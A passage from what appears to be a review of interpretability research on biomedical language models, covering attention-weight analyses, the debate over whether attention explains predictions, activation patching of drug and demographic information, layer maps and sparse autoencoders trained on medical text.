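None of these newer tests repeats BioLAMA's prompts, so they can't show how much of the improvement since 2021 comes from better models. The format made a large difference even in the older results. With the same pretraining and facts from the same databases, BioBERT's average top-1 score on BioLAMA was 0.71% with Contrastive-Probe, 1.75% with handwritten prompts and 4.70% with learned ones.

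## What attention weights show

Attention weights set how much each token draws on every other token, so they might reveal how a biomedical model connects a drug with the protein it blocks. In PubMedBERT, the attention between two entities helps predict whether a sentence relates them. The other biomedical evidence is more limited, consisting mostly of a few heatmaps, many of them from attention layers that researchers added on top of the language model. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions.

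### The weights for three tokens

Take the sentence "erlotinib inhibits EGFR" and treat each word as one token. With invented dot products between the query q of "inhibits" and each token's key k, a head would calculate its weights for "inhibits" as follows, scaling by √64, or 8, and then dividing each exponential by the sum of all three:

| Token j | q·k | q·k / 8 | exp(q·k / 8) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
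| erlotinib | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| inhibits | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| EGFR | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |

The head's output for "inhibits" is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A heatmap of this head would show a dark line from "inhibits" to "EGFR". But if the value vector for "erlotinib" has a length of 3 and the one for "EGFR" a length of 0.2, "erlotinib" contributes a vector of length 0.34 and "EGFR" one of length 0.17. Karimi and Rezaeian therefore distinguish weight-based analysis from norm-based analysis, which also accounts for the lengths of the value vectors.

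Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "EGFR" also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large attention weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

### Heads in general BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some heads attend mainly according to position. Four put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five do so on the next token.

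Many other heads put most of their weight on the separator. In layers 6 to 10, it gets over half of all attention, although a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, but this seems unlikely because separators put over 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. Small changes in the attention to separators also barely affect BERT's output from layer 5 upward.

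In the syntax test, an attention head's prediction is the word it gives the most weight, and this is compared with the grammatical annotation of newspaper sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each grammatical relation. The baseline always picks the word a fixed distance away, using the distance that works best.

| Relation | Best head, % | Baseline, % |
|---|---|---|
| Article and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
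| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the results somewhat, but can't plausibly account for gaps of more than 40 points. No single head does well at syntax overall, and for some relations the best head does no better than a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away. Another head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that matches the main words of the two mentions.

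Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, along with fixed word vectors. For 77% of words, the probe correctly identified the word they depend on. Its accuracy was only 30% with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, and a network that used just word vectors and distances reached 58%. Pretraining must therefore have put a good deal of syntax into the attention weights.

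There is much less evidence about whether biomedical models show the same patterns. *A prefix and attention map discrimination fusion guided attention*, a study of entity recognition, plotted the heads of a fine-tuned BioBERT for one sentence about a hereditary immune deficiency. Several heads showed the same diagonal stripes, which appear when tokens attend mostly to themselves or to a neighbor. BioBERT starts from BERT's weights, so it would be surprising if these patterns had disappeared.

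### Attention layers added to biomedical models

Two early biomedical studies plotted attention from an extra network, not from the language model's own heads. *UW-BHI at MEDIQA 2019* (Kearns, Lau and Thomas, 2019) compared three kinds of embedding on MedNLI, the medical inference test. The first came from ClinicalBERT. The second, ESP, came from a database of 94 million relations that software had extracted from PubMed. The third, Cui2Vec, represents UMLS concepts by how they occur in notes, papers and insurance claims. Each set of vectors went into the same inference model, which encodes the premise and hypothesis with recurrent networks and then uses attention to align words between the two.

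Accuracy was 81.2% with ClinicalBERT, 77.8% with ESP and 65.2% with Cui2Vec. The test had only 405 pairs, and ClinicalBERT's lead over ESP was statistically significant only for entailment.

Kearns and colleagues illustrate the alignments with two heatmaps. In one, the premise is that a patient takes aspirin daily and denies using other NSAIDs (a class of painkillers), and the hypothesis is that the patient takes Advil regularly. The model using ESP aligned "Advil" with "NSAIDs" and correctly predicted a contradiction. In the other, the premise is that a patient will be spending time with family who are coming to visit, and the hypothesis is that the family has no plans to visit yet. The model using ClinicalBERT aligned "plans" with "spending time" and "not" with "will be" and "are coming". Kearns and colleagues conclude that ESP captures hierarchies of medical terms and that BERT covers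 ordinary language more broadly. They report that the Advil pattern recurred but not how often, and each heatmap comes from a single training run. The heatmaps may show what the inference model learned to do with the vectors, but they contain no information about ClinicalBERT's attention heads.

Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020), in *Investigation of BERT Model on Biomedical Relation Extraction*, added an attention layer on top of BioBERT. Ordinarily, the classifier uses only the start marker's final vector. Their layer also computes a weighted average of the final vectors of all the other tokens in the sentence:

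αᵢ = exp(hᵢ·K) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ·K)

Here hᵢ is the final vector of token i, and K is a single vector learned during fine-tuning. The classifier receives this average together with the start marker's vector. F1 rose from 81.0 to 82.5 on protein-protein interactions, from 78.4 to 80.7 on drug-drug interactions, and from 75.7 to 76.8 on chemical-protein relations.

Su and Vijay-Shanker show the weights for three sentences, one from each task. Plain BioBERT got all three wrong and the new model got them right, so they are not a random sample. The layer puts large weights on trigger words, which express the relation: "activates" in the protein sentence, "inhibits" in the drug sentence, and "mediated" in the third. *Investigation of improving the pre-training and fine-tuning of BERT model*, the later journal version, also shows three examples and calls the attention analysis preliminary.

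Better evidence comes from averaging the weights of words within three places of an entity, across all sentences that state a relation. The lists of the ten highest word stems for each task include many trigger words, such as "interact", "bind" and "inhibit", but also "human", "protein", "use" and "novel". For the six trigger words tested, the weights were much larger in sentences that relate the two entities than in sentences that don't. This suggests that the layer responds to context and not merely to the word. However, the weights in a sentence add up to 1, so any word tends to get less in a longer sentence. The comparison doesn't adjust for length, and unrelated pairs may often come from long sentences that list many names.

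The added attention weights describe only part of what determines the classifier's answer, because information about a trigger word can also reach the classifier through the start marker's vector, which draws on the whole sentence. When Su and Vijay-Shanker removed that vector and kept only the attention layer, F1 fell from 80.7 to 78.6 on drugs and from 76.8 to 75.4 on chemicals, but rose slightly on proteins.

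### Attention between entities in PubMedBERT

*Enhancing Biomedical Knowledge Discovery for Diseases* probed PubMedBERT's attention heads as well as its vectors, for which layers 10 and 11 did best. For each pair of entities in a sentence, the researchers averaged the attention weights from one entity's tokens to the other's, in both directions. They trained linear classifiers on these averages to predict whether the sentence relates the two entities.

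Attention scores from layer 12 gave the best results, better even than a classifier that used scores from all the layers. The most informative heads were 6 and 9. The study reports scores for individual layers and heads only as plots, so the exact margins are not available. The tests used the Rett syndrome data, which contain 5,259 entity pairs. The study also assembled 8,565 pairs about Alzheimer's disease but did not report probes on them.

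For comparison, labels drawn at random in the training proportions scored 54%, which is too easy a baseline. Answering "related" every time would score 66%, because 616 of the 937 test pairs are related and the measure used, micro-averaged F1, equals accuracy when there are two classes. PubMedBERT fine-tuned on the task scored about 90%, and two additional experts averaged 92% on a sample of 300 pairs.

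The study reports no random-label control and no probe of an untrained model. A control for distance would be even more useful. Names that appear close together may be more likely to be related, and heads that follow position put more weight on nearby tokens, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting distance alone. Clark and colleagues' baselines would have helped rule this out.

The result for heads 6 and 9 is harder to interpret. BERT's heads are numbered separately in each layer, and heads with the same number share no weights. The study appears to combine same-numbered heads across layers, so "head 6" would not be a single component of the model. When many heads are compared, one can also easily score well by chance. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, which tested whether general BERT's heads distinguish the doer of an action from its recipient, corrected its significance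 tests for all 144 heads. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a single head would then need a p-value below 0.00035.

The same researchers used attention to find words relevant to both entities. They multiplied the weight that each word receives from the first entity by the weight it receives from the second, averaged the products over the heads, and used the averages to weight the token vectors in a context vector. If "inhibits" receives 0.5 from the drug and 0.4 from the protein, its product is 0.2, but if it receives nothing from the protein, its product is 0. In the probes, the context vector was generally no better than the entities' own vectors, though it did well in layers 10 and 11.

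After fine-tuning, PubMedBERT classified relations into four types nearly as well with the context vector as with markers around the entities, with F1 scores of 74.0 and 74.5. In BioGPT, a generative model trained on PubMed, the context vector did much worse than the markers, at 66.5 against 72.2. This is probably because tokens in BioGPT can attend only to text to their left. The first entity therefore puts no weight on the words between the two names, where the verb often is, so the product of the two entities' attention weights is zero for those words.

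*Reduction of supervision for biomedical knowledge discovery* later built relation detectors from the attention weights in layers 10 and 11 of PubMedBERT. It chose those layers because of the earlier probes, so it does not independently test those probes' findings.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Su and Vijay-Shanker's heatmaps may not show that the model found a relation *because* of the word "activates". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against drawing such conclusions from attention weights. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

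In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights identify the words that most affect a model's prediction. They used recurrent networks with one attention layer. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. One was to recognize whether a patient had a code for diabetes, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anemia. They ranked the words by how much the prediction responded to each and compared this with the ranking by attention. On the two clinical tasks, the average correlations were only 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With a simpler network that encoded each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.81.

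Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random, and in many cases the prediction hardly changed. They also searched for the most different weights α̃ that would keep the prediction ŷ nearly the same:

maximize JSD(α̃, α), subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. The search often found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. The three-token example shows how this can happen. If the value vectors for "erlotinib" and "EGFR" are the same, swapping their weights changes the heatmap but not the output. Recurrent networks make similar value vectors likely because they mix information from the whole text into every position.

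For patients who did have diabetes, however, changing the attention weights on their summaries usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease when the model gives them weight.

In a related experiment, Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often did not change, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

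Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search was too unconstrained because it chose new weights for each text separately, with no check that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They distinguished *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its output.

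They then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention:

loss = change in prediction − λ KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

KL divergence also measures how far the two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. A further test used a network that processes each word without its context, in place of the recurrent network, and weighted the words by another model's attention. If those weights pick out the important words, this simpler network should do well. The table gives F1 on the clinical tasks.

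| Model | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with its learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent network with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Adversary with clearly different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word network, original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word network, adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

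The adversaries in the third row kept the original accuracy with an average JSD of 0.41 on diabetes and 0.48 on anemia. This supports Jain and Wallace, although their own search had exaggerated how easily attention can vary. On diabetes, the original attention guided the simpler network far better than the adversary's did, which suggests that it picks out useful words. But that comparison used a more extreme adversary, whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. The comparison on film reviews is fairer because the adversary there still scored 0.905. The simpler network scored only 0.700 when guided by that adversary's attention, and 0.905 when guided by the original. On anemia, the two kinds of attention were equally useful.

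Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should discourage anyone from treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, and Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Later work has not settled the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversaries that produce different attention in question answering and inference. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They propose "efficient attention", which isolates the parts of the weights that affect the output, and find that these parts play a causal role in tasks that depend on context. This supports explanations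 based on filtered attention more than those based on ordinary heatmaps.

### What follows for the biomedical results

The dispute bears most directly on Su and Vijay-Shanker's heatmaps. Trigger words may be a favorable case, since "activates" between two protein names is strong evidence of a relation, just as a few words are strong evidence of diabetes. But Su and Vijay-Shanker did not shuffle the weights, make them equal or train an adversary. Their closest test was leaving out the layer, which lowered the score by only 1.1 to 2.3 points, so BioBERT can evidently find most of the relations without these weights. The heatmaps offer a plausible explanation of three predictions, but whether it is faithful remains untested.

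Kearns and colleagues' alignments may also reflect chance variation between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points, and its attention on summaries without diabetes already differed considerably from run to run. Attempts to train adversaries for inference tasks failed, which counts slightly in favor of the alignments, but those attempts used different models and data.

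The dispute largely doesn't affect the PubMedBERT probes, because they test what information the attention contains, not why the model gave an answer. Clark and colleagues defend their own study on the same grounds, arguing that a head that has learned a grammatical relation is of interest even if a later task doesn't always use it. The missing controls matter more for such findings than the dispute does. The 2019 experiments also changed a single attention layer, while PubMedBERT has 144 heads whose effects pass through later layers. Measuring one head's contribution to the output therefore requires intervening on that head.

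Few studies from 2025 or 2026 examine the attention heads of biomedical models in this way. Recent work mostly evaluates attention as something to show users. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) notes that attention's value as an explanation is still debated, and studies how visualizing it affects the perceived usefulness of a system that classifies medical documents.

Attention can also fail the weaker standard of plausibility, which requires only that an explanation resemble a human's. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) took the highest-weighted words from three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes and compared them with evidence marked by people. Matches with whole marked passages were close to zero at every cutoff, and including more words added false matches faster than correct ones. PLM-ICD, the only one built on a pretrained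 language model, did best, but the study concludes that none of the three gives explanations like a human's. The models might still have relied on the highest-weighted words, since an implausible explanation can be faithful.

Clinical researchers still use attention as a measure of importance. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned the general model LLaMA-3 to grade patients' fitness for surgery. To measure how much each phrase contributed to the grade, it averaged the last layer's attention over all heads and ranked phrases by the attention between them and the final output token. Averaging hides any specialized heads, and the ranking leaves out the value vectors. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review from the same year, says that treating attention weights as importance scores is a common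 error in clinical AI.

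## Locating medical knowledge in larger generative models

Most intervention experiments on medical knowledge, such as activation patching, use generative models with billions of parameters. Most of these are general models, with or without later fine-tuning on medical text, rather than biomedical models like BioBERT and PubMedBERT. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how language models handle medicine than about what biomedical pretraining adds.

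### Writing from left to right

A generative model such as Meta's Llama is a stack of attention and feed-forward parts, like BERT, but it produces text one token at a time. Given "clonidine can treat", it computes a vector for each token, layer by layer. It then multiplies the last token's final vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model picks "hyper", it adds it to the text and repeats the process, perhaps picking "tension" next.

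Tokens in these models draw only on text to their left, and the information a model encodes about clonidine must reach the last token through attention before it can affect the next word. Researchers try to trace this movement by intervening at different layers and tokens.

### Patching the names of drug groups

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on two 32-layer models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model, and OpenBioLLM-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned on biomedical text.

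Each question offers two compounds. One asks which compound belongs to the "vasoconstrictor agents", with ergotamine (a migraine drug that narrows blood vessels) as answer A and araldite (an epoxy resin) as answer B. A second version asks about "bronchoconstrictor agents", which narrow the airways, and its correct answer is B. Khwaja and colleagues ran the model on the first version and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it on the second version, and finally repeated that run while overwriting one vector with its saved counterpart. If D is the logit of A minus the logit of B, the effect of the patch is

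effect = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second)

Suppose D is 3 for the first version and −2 for the second. If the patch raises it from −2 to 1.8, the effect is 3.8/5, or 0.76. An effect of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference for A.

Patching makes sense only if the model can answer the questions. OpenBioLLM answered 92% correctly and the general Llama 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. BioGPT, the only one of the five tested models pretrained from scratch on biomedical text, got 60%. It is also much smaller and older than the others, so its score is not evidence against biomedical pretraining.

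In both Llama models, patching the tokens of the drug group's name changed the answer in roughly the first ten layers. Khwaja and colleagues also patched the feed-forward outputs alone. Patching one layer at a time had little effect, so they patched windows of about ten neighboring layers. Windows in layers 0 to 10 had strong effects at the drug-group tokens, with an average maximum of 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt.

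Khwaja and colleagues conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug groups, but their patches support a weaker claim. The two versions of a question differ only in the group's name. Restoring that name's vector before the first layer amounts to changing the word back, which would restore the answer in any model that can do the task. The effect fades after about layer 10, presumably because attention has moved the information to other tokens. These results don't show which layer connects ergotamine with narrowed blood vessels. The feed-forward patches are better evidence because they don't change the word, but each one spans ten layers, almost a third of the model.

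The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the drug group's name, whereas earlier work on general facts had found them at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that drug groups may involve a different mechanism. A simpler explanation is that both names in the example end in "agents", so the last token's vector can differ between the two versions only through information from earlier tokens.

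Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell adrenergic alpha-agonists, which stimulate a receptor, from alpha-antagonists, which block it. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance. Probes on the sum of the name's token vectors were 100% accurate even before the first layer, which they take as evidence that the initial embeddings already contain the meaning. But before the first layer, a Llama token's vector depends only on which token it is. The sum is therefore practically the same in all 300 prompts about agonists, and the probe only has to distinguish one fixed vector from another, which it could do equally well for two nonsense words.

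### Changing a patient's gender or race

A patch is more informative when it changes something the prompt leaves open. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Women made up 98% of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis. The actual US proportions are about 64% and 76%.

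Ahsan and colleagues ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the feed-forward output for "Male" at each layer. They then copied it into the run that generates the description, trying every layer and token in turn. They scored each patch by how far it raised the probability p of the word "Male" towards 1:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The score is 0.5 if p rises from 0.02 to 0.51. The average score over six diseases was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the vector there unchanged did not reverse the patients' gender, but copying it at double strength or more made every patient male. Other details changed little, and the new texts were about as predictable to a separate language model as the old ones, which suggests that their quality had not suffered.

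The vector for "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, worked too. At five times its original strength, it also turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 everyday sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers. A vector from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the proportion of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling. The model evidently derives a gender from some diseases and encodes it in a form that works outside medicine. But scaling up a vector can push a model beyond its normal range, so the scaled patches are weaker evidence than the unscaled one of how the model usually sets a patient's gender.

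Race was harder to change than gender, and the best layer depended on the race. Without patching, OLMo made 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian. Unscaled patches at layer 4 made 98% of the patients Hispanic, 72% Black or 13% white, depending on the target race. At layer 19, the corresponding figures were 1%, 18% and 17%. Patching several neighboring layers together often helped, but even the best setting made only 61% of the patients white. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about race more widely than information about gender.

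They then used patching to look for bias. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that reveal gender, and prompted the model to judge whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model output "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often after a "female" patch than after a "male" one, and 8.25 points more often after a "Black" patch than after a "white" one. These differences are averages over four prompts and varied a good deal (±2.2 and ±5.8). Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same directions. OLMo was the only model in the study, so a model pretrained on biomedical text might encode gender and race elsewhere.

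### Removing layers to map medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, tried to map where five models process ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. Four are general models, and the fifth, MedGemma-27B, is a medical version of one of them, Gemma3-27B.

In one method, layer removal, they asked the model a question, such as what side effects metformin has, and recorded the answer. Then they switched off one layer, so that each token's vector passed through it unchanged, and asked again. GPT-4o compared the two answers and scored the damage from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish). They repeated this for every layer. A high score identifies a layer that the model depends on, but possibly for grammar rather than pharmacology. Their prompts cover only medicine and age, so the scores can't distinguish between the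 two.

They combined layer removal with activation patching and two other methods. One measures how sensitive the right answer is to small changes in each layer's weights. The other measures how well the vectors sort into known groups, such as drugs for the same medical specialty. For Llama3.3-70B, a general model with 80 layers, the map places these subjects as follows:

| Subject | Layers |
|---|---|
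| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that most of this model's medical knowledge is in the first half of its layers. For Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most methods pointed to the second half. The maps therefore don't support a general rule about where medical knowledge is stored in language models.

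The maps for three of the methods would also show some pattern even if the scores differed only by chance, because they mark whichever layers have smoothed scores in the top quarter.

The patching results for doses are especially hard to interpret. The prompts asked whether a patient who took 5 mg or 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, would be "stable" or "dead". The effects below use the same formula as in the drug-group study, so they should normally lie between 0 and 1.

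| Model | Training | Best layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | General | 79 | 2.64 ± 1.36 |
| Gemma3-27B | General | 8 | 0.92 ± 0.61 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical version of Gemma3 | 0 | 1.71 ± 1.49 |
| Qwen-32B | General | 0 | 7.33 ± 12.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 23 | 4.23 ± 11.04 |

An effect of 7 can arise when a model hardly distinguishes the two doses before the patch. If D is 1.0 for one dose and 0.9 for the other, a patch that raises it from 0.9 to 1.6 has an effect of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The wide spreads suggest that this happened often. Llama's best layer was also its last, where a patch largely overwrites the answer. This layer is far outside the map's range for doses.

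The comparison of Gemma with MedGemma is more useful, because the two share a design. Marinescu and colleagues measured grouping with the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a vector's average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and negative when vectors lie closer to another group than to their own. For symptoms, the best scores were −0.10 for Gemma and −0.08 for MedGemma, both at layer 12. For diseases, they were −0.01 and −0.03, both at layer 61. By this measure, medical training barely changed the arrangement.

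Marinescu and colleagues ran some of the measurements on six more medical models. Two of these, PMC-LLaMA-13B and Meditron-70B, are the closest to biomedical pretraining, since their developers continued pretraining general models on medical text. The six models' best scores for grouping drugs by specialty were 0.13 to 0.26, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 for the original five. But most of the six are Llama models, and general Llama already scored 0.19, so the difference may come from the model family. The dose patches were even less stable than in the original five, with an effect of 21.25 ± 46.75 in ClinicalCamel-70B.

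### A general and a medical Llama on medical jargon

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. They used terms from patient records that experts had marked as hard for a reader with a seventh-grade education.

In the first task, the model sees a term in a sentence from a record and picks the term's definition from five options. The four wrong definitions resemble the right one; for example, the choices for "aorta" include descriptions of other large blood vessels. In the second task, the model decides whether a term is jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

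| Task | Chance | General Llama | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions (1,495 items) | 20 | 76.1 (73.8–78.2) | 74.1 (71.8–76.3) |
| Recognizing jargon (2,990 items) | 50 | 58.8 (57.0–60.6) | 53.1 (51.3–54.9) |

The gap on definitions is small and sensitive to the prompt's wording. It shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap on recognizing jargon is statistically significant and persisted in every version of the prompt they tested.

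UltraMedical's lower score on the second task comes from answering "jargon" more often. It did so on 563 items where the general model answered "not jargon", while the reverse happened on only two. UltraMedical was right about 196 of the 563, such as "dressings" in a note about surgery, and wrong about the other 367, such as "elevated" and "vaccination". This looks more like a lower threshold for calling something jargon than a poorer understanding of medical terms.

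Some of those 367 errors are debatable too. The "not jargon" terms came from the same list that experts had marked as hard. Keng and Sun moved a term to the "not jargon" set if its medical definition resembled a non-medical definition in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. When a model labeled such a term jargon, the label often matched the experts' judgment.

To see where the difference arises, Keng and Sun split each answer into contributions from 1,056 components: 32 attention heads and one feed-forward part in each of 32 layers. Every component adds its output to the running vector, so the final logits are a sum:

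logits = Σⱼ wⱼ (U_Y · Cⱼ)

Here Cⱼ is the output of component j after normalization, U_Y contains the rows of the output matrix for the possible answers, and wⱼ is a weight that normally equals 1. Suppose three components add 2.5, −0.8 and −0.5 to the logit of "jargon" minus the logit of "not jargon". The total is 1.2, so the model answers "jargon". If the first component's weight is set to 0, the total becomes −1.3 and the model answers "not jargon".

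The formula also gives the accuracy each component would have if it alone decided every answer. On definitions, one head in layer 26 of the general model would get 75.5% right, almost as many as the whole model. Four of the top five components are the same in both models. Keng and Sun compared the full rankings using a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical orders. It was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for recognizing jargon. They conclude that fine-tuning changed how strongly components contribute rather than where the knowledge is.

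The evidence for this is good for definitions. Switching off the 20 best components reduced both models to guessing, while switching off random ones did much less damage. Switching off one head in layer 17 had the largest effect, lowering the general model's score by 6.5 points and UltraMedical's by 7.3. The evidence is weak for recognizing jargon. The two models share none of their top five components, and switching off the best components did no more harm than switching off random ones. When many components score only slightly above 50%, chance can easily determine their order.

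Keng and Sun then trained only the weights wⱼ, using 1,200 jargon examples. UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the original gap to the general model, whose own accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. In UltraMedical, the training reduced the weights of a feed-forward part in layer 29 and a head in layer 30 to almost zero. The reweighted UltraMedical no longer classed "addiction" and "tablet" as jargon. It corrected 270 such false alarms but missed 146 terms that it had recognized before. On definitions, reweighting raised UltraMedical's accuracy only from 74.1% to 74.2%.

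Some components in the general model also respond to jargon outside medicine. One head in layer 20 would get 76.9% right on terms from materials science and 56.2% on medical ones, but only 50.5% on ordinary yes/no questions. Keng and Sun chose it from over a thousand components, which inflates its scores, but the materials science score is too high for selection alone to explain. The model may therefore recognize medical jargon partly through a general sensitivity to technical vocabulary.

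A single pair of models is enough to disprove the assumption that medical fine-tuning always improves the handling of medical terms, but not to show that it usually does harm, because another dataset or training method might have produced a better model. Keng and Sun tried to fine-tune a controlled version themselves, but the results were too unreliable to use. In the drug-group study, the fine-tuned OpenBioLLM scored two points higher than a general Llama. Neither comparison involves pretraining from scratch on biomedical text. The decomposition also covers only what each component adds directly to the answer, so fine-tuning could have changed how earlier components influence later ones without affecting the rankings.

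### Sparse autoencoders

A layer or an attention head handles many concepts at once. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few items, or features, from a large learned dictionary. For a vector x from the language model, the autoencoder computes

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z has one number for each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function g sets most of z to zero. In one common version, it keeps only numbers above a learned threshold, and in another, called TopK, it keeps the k largest. With a threshold, training minimizes

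loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. The language model itself doesn't change.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the dictionary contained three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The vector (1.7, 1.1) is 1.7 times the first feature plus 1.1 times the second. Twice the third feature gives (1.6, 1.2), with a squared error of 0.02. If the penalty λ for each active feature is 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.2 and the approximate one 0.12, so training favors the single feature. Researchers hope that such features correspond to concepts, and they name each one after the texts that activate it most.

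### Dictionaries trained on medical text

Most public dictionaries are trained on general text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that these use their limited number of features for common patterns and miss finer medical ones. They built medical dictionaries for Google's general-purpose Gemma-2 models by training autoencoders on layer 20 vectors from about 195,000 medical questions.

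The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the vectors than GemmaScope, a public set for the same models, where the explained fraction is 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). A linear formula could predict less of their remaining error from x, which suggests that they had missed fewer simple features. Examples from the medical dictionaries include features for infectious mononucleosis, the femur and the sense of taste, while those from GemmaScope include features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

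A dictionary should fit the kind of text it was trained on, so the better fit is expected. About 94% of the questions come from one set of medical entrance exams, and some of the gain may reflect how those questions are written. Not every feature is a medical concept. One, which O'Neill and colleagues call a "lapse" feature, responds to "prolapse" of both a heart valve and the uterus, so it may detect a word fragment rather than a disease.

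Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for broader concepts in eleven Qwen and Gemma models, some general and some with medical training. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, which medical coders had assigned to 17 disease chapters such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The best single feature for each chapter separated its summaries from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models (guessing gives 0.5). A probe using the whole vector reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

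Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that these features respond to the clinical situation and not just its vocabulary. Of the ten best features for a chapter, only two or three activated on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and fewer than one on summaries from the neighboring chapter. However, the features separated the chapters almost as well in the earliest layers, where vectors contain little context. Averaging such vectors over a summary gives something close to a list of its words, so vocabulary could explain much of the result. Shuffling the words in each summary would test this.

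They also used the features to intervene. For each chapter C, they computed a direction

v_C = W_dec (z̄_C − z̄_other)

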